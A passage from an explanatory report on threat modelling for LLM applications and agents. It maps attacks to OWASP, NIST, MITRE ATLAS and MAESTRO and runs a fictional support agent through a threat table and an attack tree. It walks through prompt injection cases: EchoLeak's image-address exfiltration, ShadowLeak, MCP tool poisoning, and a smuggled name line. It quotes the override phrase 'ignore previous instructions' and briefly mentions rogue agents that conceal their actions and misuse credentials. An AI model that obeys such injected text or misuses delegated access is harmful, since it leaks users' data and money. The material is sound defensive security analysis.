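| 8 | LLM08 Hidden context exposure | ASI08 Cascading failures |
| 9 | LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | LLM10 Improper output handling | ASI10 Rogue agents |

The order of the 2026 list comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Some other reports give a different order. Entries are numbered by rank, so their numbers change between editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. "LLM06" therefore meant excessive agency in the previous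 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one, so the number is ambiguous without the year.

The email attack falls under the first three entries. The stranger's text is prompt injection, the loss of the contracts is sensitive information disclosure, and the assistant's ability to search files and send mail unsupervised is excessive agency. These are a technique, an outcome and a design fault, so the categories don't follow a single principle. That is acceptable in a list of things to worry about, but it causes trouble when counting incidents by category, because the count depends on which of the three the analyst picks.

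OWASP also defines prompt injection more broadly than most. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the definition as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, whether from an attacker or a legitimate user. That includes jailbreaks, and it could include an email that an honest manager pastes in without noticing an instruction inside it. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images or audio.

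Sotiropoulos and colleagues file EchoLeak under goal hijack (ASI01) in the agentic list, so the attack on Fabrikam belongs there too. It also fits the next two entries. Microsoft's description of tool misuse (ASI02) includes chaining legitimate tools unsafely, and the assistant chains a file search to an outgoing email. Its description of identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) includes exploiting delegated trust, and the assistant uses access the manager delegated to it. OWASP's choice of ASI01 reflects where the attack began.

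Neither list has a separate entry for spoofing, but several entries cover forms of it. Forged messages between agents come under ASI07, and stolen credentials under ASI03. A false tool server would fit ASI04. OWASP includes the malicious replacement of a model in its supply chain entry (LLM04), which might cover an impostor posing as Fabrikam's model provider.

Misuse is also spread across several categories. OWASP puts copying a model by collecting its answers under unbounded consumption, as one of the harms of allowing unlimited requests. Accidental misuse overlaps with misinformation, which covers wrong output credible enough to influence a decision. "Tool misuse" means an agent's misuse of its own tools, usually because an outsider has manipulated it. Neither list has a clear place for a user who harms other people with a working model, since the application itself is not harmed.

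OWASP's entry for rogue agents, published seven months before the Hugging Face incident, is the closest match to it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the entry as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The agents' use of other people's credentials in the incident would also fit ASI03.

### MAESTRO: the part of the system

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team looks for threats in each layer, then for threats that cross layers.

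The email attack crosses at least three layers. The email arrives through data operations, the foundation model follows the instructions hidden in it, and the agent framework runs the tools. A stolen key would belong mainly to the deployment and infrastructure layer, and a false agent to the agent ecosystem layer. The layers are useful for deciding who should fix what, because different people usually run them. They don't classify motive well, and a user's dishonest purpose doesn't fit in any of them.

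Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use a similar scheme with five layers. They place direct injection in the user interface and indirect injection in the application, where plugins and documents bring in outside text. Sorting by location separates two attacks that most of the other catalogues keep close together, which is useful for a team deciding where to put a check.

### The email attack in every catalogue

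| Catalogue | Sorted mainly by | Where the email attack goes |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Violated property | Elevation of privilege and information disclosure; some analysts would choose tampering or spoofing |
| STRIDE-AI | Redefined STRIDE classes | Alignment bypass, under elevation of privilege |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacker's objective | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under privacy compromises (NISTAML.03) |
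| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactics and techniques | A sequence: prompt injection, collection of files, removal of the data |
| OWASP language-model list (2026) | Application risk | LLM01, with LLM02 and LLM03 |
| OWASP agentic list (2025) | Application risk | ASI01, with ASI02 and ASI03 |
| MAESTRO | Architectural layer | Data operations, foundation models and agent frameworks |

Some catalogue entries describe a technique, and others describe an outcome. Suppose the attack involved no hidden text, and the manager, who is about to join a competitor, asked the assistant for the contracts and sent them to her new employer herself. Every entry that describes a technique, including NISTAML.015, LLM01 and ASI01, would no longer apply. The entries that describe an outcome, information disclosure in STRIDE and LLM02 in OWASP, would still apply because confidential data left through a channel that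 Fabrikam didn't authorise.

Suppose she asks only for a polite letter about a change of bank details, as the dishonest manager did in the earlier abuse case, and uses it to divert a customer's payment. No private data has leaked and no tool has done anything unusual. NIST's heading for misuse describes her purpose, but the only attack listed under it is one she didn't need. A team relying only on the catalogues could easily leave this fraud out of its threat model, although the customer might lose more than Fabrikam would lose over the contracts.

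### Overlap and validation

Critics can argue that the catalogues' categories overlap so much that a label conveys little. One email matched three entries in each of OWASP's lists, and SC Media reports that OWASP acknowledges in its guidance that its risks increasingly overlap. There is also little evidence that using any particular catalogue makes a system safer.

The best answer to the first complaint is that people use the catalogues for different jobs. A developer reviewing an application wants a short list of common faults, an investigator reconstructing an intrusion wants the steps in order, and a researcher comparing attacks wants a consistent way to describe objectives. No single arrangement would suit all of them, so the same attack appears in each catalogue.

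Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, coded 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP list for language models and found "substantial but uneven alignment". They identified three kinds of gap: ATLAS had few cases for some OWASP categories, some weaknesses were specific to one type of input or output, and the OWASP list didn't capture attackers' preparations.

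The last gap supports the idea that the catalogues serve different purposes. An attacker's preparation happens outside the application, so there is little reason to include it in a list of application risks. The first gap is harder to explain. Either attackers seldom exploit those weaknesses or the people who report incidents seldom notice them, and the comparison can't show which.

Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people work on them. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's catalogue, also sat on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic list. This overlap probably makes the terminology more consistent, but any agreement it produces isn't independent confirmation.

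For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP compared its experts' ranking of risks with thousands of incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. The comparison tests whether the risks are in the right order, but not whether two analysts would file the same incident under the same entry or whether the list helps teams find threats they would otherwise miss.

Translating between catalogues is getting easier. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, connects 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 other frameworks. A company that has to satisfy several auditors can use it to avoid repeating work. But the crosswalk doesn't help with threats that have no entry in those lists, such as the case of the manager with the polite letter.

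The argument that the catalogues do different jobs therefore justifies overlap between catalogues well, but overlap within a single list less well. It doesn't address the complaint about validation. The safest course for Fabrikam is to write out each threat in full before adding catalogue numbers, and to keep a threat in the model even if no number fits.

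## How does a security team model these threats together with ordinary attacks?

It is better to put these threats and ordinary attacks in one threat model. A company that adds a language model to its software still has databases, passwords and web pages, and an attacker can use a new flaw to reach an old one. If one team models prompt injection and another models SQL injection, neither may notice an attack that uses both.

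Suppose Fabrikam opens an online shop and builds an agent to handle customers' email. The agent reads each message, searches the customer database, issues refunds and sends replies.

### Assets and limits

Microsoft advises teams to list their assets before they consider attacks. Fabrikam's list begins with the customer database, the money available for refunds and the credentials that the agent uses to reach both. It also includes the agent's instructions, the accuracy of its replies and customers' trust in them. Microsoft says teams often protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness too little, although failures involving them do the most lasting damage.

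Fabrikam's team uses the list to decide what the agent must never do, whatever the benefit. The agent must never pay a refund to anyone except the person who paid for the order, show one customer's data to another, or approve its own requests. For now these limits are only sentences in the system prompt.

Microsoft adds that if a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, it should rethink the feature. Fabrikam's team drops its plan to let the agent change a customer's email address on request, because whoever controls that address can reset the customer's password.

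### The data-flow diagram

Threat models often describe the simplified system in the design documents, so Fabrikam's engineers check their diagram against the running code. A message takes this route:

1. A customer's email arrives at the mail server, which checks the sender's signature and saves the message in the mail store.
2. A program called the prompt builder collects the email, the customer's name and recent orders, the refund policy, the tool descriptions and the system prompt. It joins them into one text.
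3. The prompt builder sends that text to the model's provider over the internet. The model returns a reply or a tool call.
4. A second program, the tool dispatcher, runs any tool call. It can search the customer database, ask the refund service to pay, or ask a courier company's tool server where a parcel is. The result goes back to the prompt builder, and the model continues.
5. The refund service pays up to $200 at once. For a larger refund, it looks in the database for an employee's approval. Employees read the case and the agent's draft reply on a web page, the staff console, and approve or refuse the refund there.
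6. The mail server sends the reply, and a log records each step.

Customers, employees, the model's provider, the courier and the company that handles card payments are all at the edge of the diagram. Real diagrams soon get larger. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) modelled a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. Their diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

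### Trust boundaries

Some of the dotted lines would appear in any web shop's diagram. One separates customers from the mail server, another separates employees' browsers from the staff console, and others separate Fabrikam from the outside companies it deals with.

The prompt builder also needs the boundary that Microsoft recommends, because assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. Fabrikam's prompt builder puts the customer's name on one line and his order status on the next. Customers can edit their own names, so one of them could add a line break to his, followed by a false line saying that an employee has approved his refund. nccdavid calls this parameter smuggling. The name comes from Fabrikam's own database, which the engineers trust, but the customer wrote it. The team therefore has to record who could have written each piece of text, as well as where Fabrikam keeps it.

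The threat model needs another boundary at the tool dispatcher. Outside text that enters the prompt can change the model's tool calls, and the arguments in those calls can change what ordinary code does. For this reason, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, splits STRIDE's tampering class into one category for the prompt builder and another for the parts that load and run tools.

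Drawing too few boundaries can hide threats. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight boundaries for a healthcare assistant and assumes that data flows inside each one are secure. If Fabrikam's team had made the same assumption but drawn a single boundary around all the company's own servers, it would have overlooked the doctored name.

### Twelve threats

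The team goes through the diagram with STRIDE, then adds Microsoft's questions about adversaries and accidents. Each threat gets an owner, the person or group who has to deal with it.

| Threat | Actor | Entry point | Technique | Asset | Outcome | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection through a tool argument | Outsider | Order number in an email | The agent copies database commands into a search | Customer database | He reads other customers' records | Database developers |
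| Script injection through model output | Outsider | Draft reply in the staff console | The draft repeats a script from his email, and the browser runs it | Employee's login session | He acts as the employee | Console developers |
| Stolen token | Thief | Refund service | He presents a copy of the agent's access token | Refund money | He requests refunds without using the agent | Identity team |
| Compromised package | Criminal who controls a software library | Routine update | The new version contains hostile code | Emails and keys on the agent's server | He copies them | Build team |
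| Indirect prompt injection | Outsider | Email attachment | Hidden text redirects the agent | Customer records | The agent sends him someone's address | Agent developers |
| Refund fraud | Real customer | Ordinary email | He lies about a damaged parcel | Refund money | He keeps the goods and the money | Finance |
| Forged manager's message | Outsider | Support mailbox | He fakes the sender's address | Refund rules | The agent makes an exception for him | Mail administrators |
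| False tool server | Impostor | List of tool servers | He copies the courier's name and tool description | Delivery addresses | He collects them and reports parcels as lost | Agent developers |
| Flood of messages | Vandal | Support mailbox | He sends thousands of long attachments | Model budget | Honest customers get no answer | Operations |
| Snooping | Employee | Staff console | She looks up someone she knows | That person's address | She turns up at the door | Support manager |
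| Denied request | Real customer | Refund records | He denies asking for a refund that he received | Evidence of the request | Fabrikam pays him twice | Finance |
| Wrong order | Nobody; an honest mistake | Date in an email | The agent reads 3 April as 4 March | Accuracy | It refunds the wrong purchase | Agent developers |

The SQL injection works without tricking the model. The attacker writes a database command where his order number should be, and the agent copies it into the search tool as it would a real number. A developer who would never trust input from a web form might overlook the risk here, because the argument comes from the company's own agent. A parameterised query stops the attack whatever the model does.

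Script injection works in a similar way. A customer's email contains a small program written for web browsers, and the draft reply quotes it. If the staff console treats the draft as part of the web page, the employee's browser runs the program while she is logged in. The console should display the draft as plain text.

The usual methods can miss several of the threats in these rows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to the parts of the email system that used a model, then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for language models. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, which the other two found. All three missed five of the nine applicable OWASP categories, including the supply chain, unsafe handling of model output and excessive agency. Fabrikam could therefore have followed any of these methods correctly and still overlooked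 the compromised package and the script in the draft. The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers decided which findings matched which category.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, suggests when a team needs more than STRIDE, using the example of an agent that books business flights. If the agent only looks up approved airlines and employees' travel profiles in an internal database, STRIDE is enough, because an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. Once the agent also deals with outside vendors and makes purchases, Bishop Fox adds the seven layers of MAESTRO.

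In the firm's combined example, the agent can write to the database of approvals, so an attacker could get it to approve its own purchases. Fabrikam's team checks for the same fault and finds that the support agent's database account can write to the table of refund approvals, although the agent only needs to read it. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations now begin by assuming that their own agents are insider threats, which makes this kind of fault easier to spot.

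### One refund fraud as an attack tree

An attacker may need to combine several threats that a table lists separately. Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack trees to connect them, and describe each threat by its preconditions, execution and final impact. The preconditions are often the most useful of these, because several attacks may share one. For example, a healthcare assistant that accepts outside text without checking it is open both to indirect injection and to false entries in its medical reference material.

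For Fabrikam, the attacker's goal is to receive a refund for an order that someone else paid for. He must meet all three conditions below (AND), but he can choose among methods for the first two (OR).

- **A refund request reaches the refund service.** Any one of these is enough:
  - Hidden text in an email enters the context window, and the model follows it and requests the refund.
  - A forged message from a manager leads the agent to request it.
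  - A thief sends the request himself with a stolen token.
- **No employee has to approve the refund.** Either of these is enough:
  - The amount is $200 or less.
  - The agent has written a false approval into the database.
- **The refund service pays the account given in the request**, without checking that this account paid for the order.

The third condition is an ordinary programming flaw. Fabrikam's developers let the agent specify an account for a refund because some customers' cards expire before the refund is due. They told the agent in the system prompt to use this option only for those customers, but the refund service never checks that the customer is one of them. The attack relies on manipulating the model through injection until the tool dispatcher passes on the model's request, after which it relies only on this missing check.

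If the refund service pays only the account that paid for the order, and sends cases with expired cards to an employee, every attack in the tree fails, because each one needs the service to pay a different account. If the team only blocked the injection, an attacker could still use the forged message or the stolen token. Removing the agent's permission to write approvals is worth doing, but an attacker could still get refunds of up to $200.

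Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar handover in their healthcare assistant. An injected prompt can tell the assistant to go ahead with a scan, but the attack usually succeeds only if the software that assigns tasks also has weak checks. They built the trees by analysis and had not yet asked doctors or security specialists to validate them.

Checking the account won't stop a customer who lies about a damaged parcel, since the money goes back to his own card. The team needs a separate attack tree for that fraud, with branches about evidence and past claims.

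### EchoLeak: an outlet that wasn't a tool

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711, is a useful test of Fabrikam's diagram because Copilot also combined outside email with private data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the target company and can only send it email. The victim is an employee whose Copilot can read her messages and files.

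The attack begins when a user asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieves an email from the attacker along with internal documents, and text in the email makes the model put confidential details into the web address of an image. The chat window automatically fetches the image when it displays the answer, which sends the details to the attacker. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the user doesn't have to click anything, though they do have to use Copilot.

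| | Fabrikam's support agent | Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text arrives by | Email to the support address | Email to an employee |
| It meets private data in | The prompt builder | Copilot's retrieval of messages and files |
| The agent can send email | Yes | No |
| Data could leave through | Replies, tool calls and images in the staff console | An image in the answer |

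Copilot could not send email on its own, so a team that checked only Copilot's tools for ways to leak data would have seen no risk. Fabrikam's first diagram has the same gap. It needs an arrow from each employee's browser to the internet, because the staff console might also load an image from an address the model wrote.

Microsoft's defences included a filter for injected text, another that removed outside links, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. The browser rule failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch pages from other addresses. When Fabrikam approves an address, it should therefore check whether the service there can forward requests to other addresses.

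Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a production system. But they report no evidence that anyone used it outside research, so the case shows that data could be taken this way, but not that any company lost data. The severity is also debatable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

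The same paper describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages, put data from them into a web address, and visit that address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the user's browser or her employer's monitoring. If Fabrikam lets its model's provider run tools such as web browsing, those requests will bypass its own dispatcher and log.

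### The Model Context Protocol study

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to the whole MCP standard. It divides an MCP system into five components: the user's application with its MCP client, the language model, the tool server, the outside data stores and tools, and the authorisation server that issues access tokens. It identifies 57 threats.

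| STRIDE class | Threats | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 22 | SQL injection |
| Information disclosure | 16 | Someone intercepts access tokens |
| Denial of service | 7 | Looping requests overload a server |
| Spoofing | 6 | A fake server imitates a real one |
| Elevation of privilege | 5 | A server acts as a confused deputy |
| Repudiation | 1 | Logs are weak or missing |

Tampering and information disclosure account for two thirds of the threats, partly because of how the researchers sorted and divided them. They put a tool with a deceptively similar name under tampering but a fake server under spoofing, and they listed several variants of poisoned tool descriptions separately. The counts don't measure how often attacks happen. Repudiation has only one entry, but it is still important because without good logs a company would struggle to investigate any of the other threats.

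Like Fabrikam's table, the list mixes older attacks, such as SQL injection, stolen tokens and command injection, with newer ones such as prompt injection. The researchers consider tool poisoning the most common and damaging client-side threat. In this form of indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The client passes the description to the model to explain what the tool does, and the instructions can take effect even when the user asks for something harmless, such as the sum of two numbers.

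Huang and colleagues tried four such attacks on seven MCP clients. They judged 16 of the 28 combinations of attack and client safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. The programming tool Cursor failed all four tests. Cline, another programming tool, blocked three attacks but ran a script from the internet in the fourth. All but one of the clients used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the software around a model can make a large difference. The products have changed since, and the paper gives only one verdict for each combination.

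Based on the study, Fabrikam's team should also treat the courier's tool description as outside text in its threat model, even when the server is genuine, because the description enters the prompt builder. A trusted server can also become malicious after an update, which Huang and colleagues call a "rug pull". Fabrikam could save the description it approved and stop using the tool if the text changes.

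### Who takes part, and what triggers a review

Microsoft considers engineering, product and design teams jointly responsible for threat modelling. At Fabrikam, the engineers who wrote the prompt builder and the refund service need to attend the session, because the flaw in the attack tree lies between their two programs. Someone from customer support can explain what stories dishonest customers tell, and someone from finance knows how refunds work in practice. A security specialist can lead the session, but she shouldn't own every threat, since she can't rewrite the refund service or change the returns policy.

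Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven members of the team that built the email system. The respondents asked for templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing work-tracking system. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They had read a report on the three methods but had not applied them, so their answers reflect what they expected to need.

Fabrikam's threat model will go out of date when the system changes, so the team agrees on four events that trigger a review:

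- **A new tool.** If the agent gains a tool that prints return labels, the team checks which details the model can set and what an attacker could do by combining labels with refunds.
- **A new data source.** If the prompt builder starts to include product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the model.
- **A new model.** A replacement may respond differently to the same email, so the team repeats every test that depends on the model's behaviour.
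- **A new permission.** If the refund limit rises from $200 to $500, a single fraudulent refund can cost more than twice as much.

Such a list can miss small changes. A developer who edits the system prompt or adds a field to the customer record may not think of the change as a new data source. Microsoft recommends frequent reviews in any case, and a scheduled review every few months would catch some of these changes.

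### Turning threats into tests

The team turns each row of the table into a task with an owner and at least one test. Some of these tests cover only ordinary code and can run without the model.

| Threat | Test | Fabrikam passes if |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection through a tool argument | Send database commands straight to the search tool | The tool treats them as an order number that doesn't exist |
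| Script injection through model output | Put a harmless script in a draft reply | The console displays it as text |
| Refund to the wrong account | Request a refund to an account that didn't pay for the order | The refund service refuses |
| False tool server | Offer the agent a server with a copied name and description | The dispatcher won't connect to it |
| Indirect prompt injection | Send the agent emails with hidden instructions, many times each | It makes no forbidden tool call, and the other controls hold if it does |

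The last test has to be repeated because the model's responses vary. Suppose an injected email succeeds in 2% of attempts. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so 50 clean runs would be weak evidence of safety. The team would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those runs would still test only that email, and an attacker can write others.

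nccdavid's advice to treat the model as a potential threat actor suggests a stronger test. The team replaces the model with a short program that always makes the worst tool call available, such as a refund to a stranger's account or a search for every customer. If the refund service and the database refuse these calls, Fabrikam knows that those two controls don't depend on the model's good behaviour. If they don't refuse, the team has found an ordinary flaw without having to invent a clever prompt.

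These tests won't catch the lying customer or the snooping employee, because each of their requests may look normal. Finance can check whether its records are enough to identify a customer who reports six damaged parcels in a month. The support manager can check whether the log shows which employee opened a record and which case she was working on.

### What ETSI and the EU AI Act require

ETSI, a European standards organisation, includes threat modelling in its current AI security standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to AI News, the standard requires organisations to model AI-specific attacks during design, keep strict track of their assets and restrict functions that a system doesn't need. A text-only system, for example, shouldn't leave its model's image and audio inputs unmanaged. Fabrikam can switch off audio, but its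 customers send photographs of damaged goods, so it has to keep image inputs and include them in its threat model.

Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the standard recognises indirect prompt injection and data poisoning as risks that need specific defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* explains that an earlier ETSI specification, TS 104 223, divides 13 principles into 72 that organisations can track. The principles cover five phases, from secure design to the end of a system's life.

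The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists EN 304 223 as valid from 31 December 2025 and records no EU directive or regulation linked to it. The standard isn't a law, but Fabrikam must meet its requirements to claim compliance or if a customer's contract demands it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but an email that takes control of a high-risk system's output would fit its description.

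These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 15 among the obligations that the Commission proposed to delay, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final amendments are in force. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those that form part of other products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

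Fabrikam's support agent probably isn't high-risk. Another law firm, COBALT, gives examples of high-risk uses that include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control, but not refunds for shop purchases. Even so, the Act's transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, so customers should be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. VdA notes an exception for providers' duty to mark AI-generated content, which starts on 2 December 2026.

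The Act calls whoever develops an AI system its "provider", so Fabrikam could be the provider of its agent even though another company trained the model. If Fabrikam later lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent may be assessing creditworthiness. Article 15 could then apply to the agent from December 2027, and the team would have to consider that date when reviewing the new tool.

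## How are likelihood and severity judged?

Fabrikam's team can't deal with all twelve threats on its list at once. To choose where to start, it has to estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do. Prompt injection is hard to rank because it tops OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications but would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked threats by recorded incidents alone.

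### The vote and the incident record

OWASP's earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the incidents and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

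OWASP gave the vote more weight because a single noisy year of data could otherwise outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. As a result, the vote largely determines the result. If each source scored risks out of ten, a risk with 10 from the vote and 0 from the incidents would get 7.5, while one with the opposite scores would get 2.5. By contrast, OWASP builds its older list of web application risks from companies' data and reserves two places for practitioners to choose in a survey, according to SANS, which trains security staff.

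OWASP explains the low count by saying, in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the list by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The effect may well be real, but the explanation makes the top ranking hard to disprove, since a high count would also have supported it. The explanation is also in some tension with Wilson's view that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, the defences that keep the count low must work mostly outside the model.

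Attacks may be rare. A Sophos contributor to SC Media calls the threat "still mostly theory", because the best-known examples are research demonstrations. Sophos sells security products, so it has no obvious reason to play down the danger.

The records may also miss attacks. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in widely used products, so an email that misdirects Fabrikam's own agent would probably never appear in one. Fabrikam might not notice it either, because its logs would show a genuine agent using valid access. If someone did report the incident, a classifier might sort it by its outcome. In a statement published by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and incidents match most clearly on excessive agency. Some of those incidents could have begun with an injection.

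Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What investigators would find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many blocked attempts in companies' logs, and frequent losses where defences are weak |
| Attacks are rare | Few attempts even against an unprotected decoy agent |
| Records miss attacks | Injected text in the context window behind incidents that someone filed under another cause |

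All three explanations could be partly true, and OWASP's count can't be used to choose between them, because a list of known flaws and harms leaves out failed attempts and successful attacks that nobody noticed.

The pattern is reversed for misinformation, which practitioners rank near the bottom but which ranks near the top by incidents. Invicti describes this gap as the widest in the list. It may exist partly because a wrong answer is easier to notice than a hidden instruction. Even so, Fabrikam's team should take misinformation seriously. One failure in its table, in which the agent misreads a date and refunds the wrong purchase, needs no attacker and may cost the company money sooner than any of the others.

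### Injections on the public web

One way around the reporting problem is to search for the malicious text itself. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so they checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to roughly 15,300.

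Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. Site operators wrote about 81% of those in the Common Crawl sample, often to keep AI systems away from their content or to detect them. The most common template in the full collection is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, which appears on 540 pages of a single site and benefits that site more directly, is an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and trust no other. About 70% of all injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

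Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

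Google gave no absolute numbers for that rise, so it could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google didn't measure whether any of the injections worked, and it thought the file-deleting example it examined was unlikely to succeed. It also found few of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private email, which is the route that matters most to Fabrikam. Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would have missed injections that avoided those phrases.

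Forcepoint, a security vendor, interprets its own data more pessimistically. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers say that finding the same templates on several domains suggests organised tools. People copying text from one another could also explain the repetition. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and many of those were harmless. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

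### What a success rate measures

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such injections work by having 13 models summarise web pages in four formats, over 5,200 trials. When the models received only a page's plain text, smaller ones followed the injected instruction up to 8% of the time. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the input then showed that the instruction was in a comment or a hidden field. If they divided the trials evenly, each model had 100 trials in each format, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from zero for any one model.

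Combining these rates with the share of pages that contain an injection gives a rough estimate of the background risk. An agent that read pages at random would follow an injected instruction between once in 1.5 million pages and once in 60 million, and most of those instructions would do little harm. The estimate is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who emails Fabrikam's agent directly, because he doesn't have to wait for the agent to find his injection.

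Researchers may also write better attacks. The messages that Edelman and colleagues carefully forged nearly always worked on routine tasks against five of six leading models, whereas most site owners write a sentence or two for any machine that visits. The tasks and models also differed. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker, the target and the number of attempts allowed.

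### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
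| 8% | 57% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Attempts are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the next, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose half of an attacker's emails work 2% of the time and the other half never work. The average success rate is 1%, but if he picks one email at random and sends it 100 times, his chance of at least one success is only 43%. In the extreme case, where one email in a hundred always works and the rest never do, resending the same one leaves his chance at 1%.

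The attacker can improve his chances by changing the wording after each failure, and improve them further if he learns from the agent's replies. The formula may then underestimate his chances. Fabrikam can reduce them by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, although a patient attacker will use more than one address.

The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the agents respond independently. If an attacker sends one email to 100,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is 1,000. But if all the agents use the same model and react in the same way, there could be a 1% chance that all 100,000 obey and a 99% chance that none do. An insurer, or a provider whose model runs in all those agents, would find this much more worrying than independent responses, although for Fabrikam alone the risk is the same in both cases.

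### Impact first

Risk managers have traditionally multiplied a threat's impact by its likelihood and addressed the highest results first. Microsoft thinks this is a mistake for very large-scale systems, because a tiny probability makes a severe threat look negligible. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million interactions, a product with two billion interactions a day will produce it 2,000 times a day. Fabrikam's agent, which handles 1,000 emails a day, would produce it about once in three years.

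Microsoft proposes using impact to set a threat's priority and likelihood to choose the kind of response. The example below applies both methods to two threats at Fabrikam, using invented figures.

| | Wrong refund | Leak of the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each time | $20 | $300,000 |
| Frequency | One email in 50 | One email in a million |
| Average cost per email | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Priority if the team multiplies | First | Second |
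| Priority under Microsoft's rule | Second | First |
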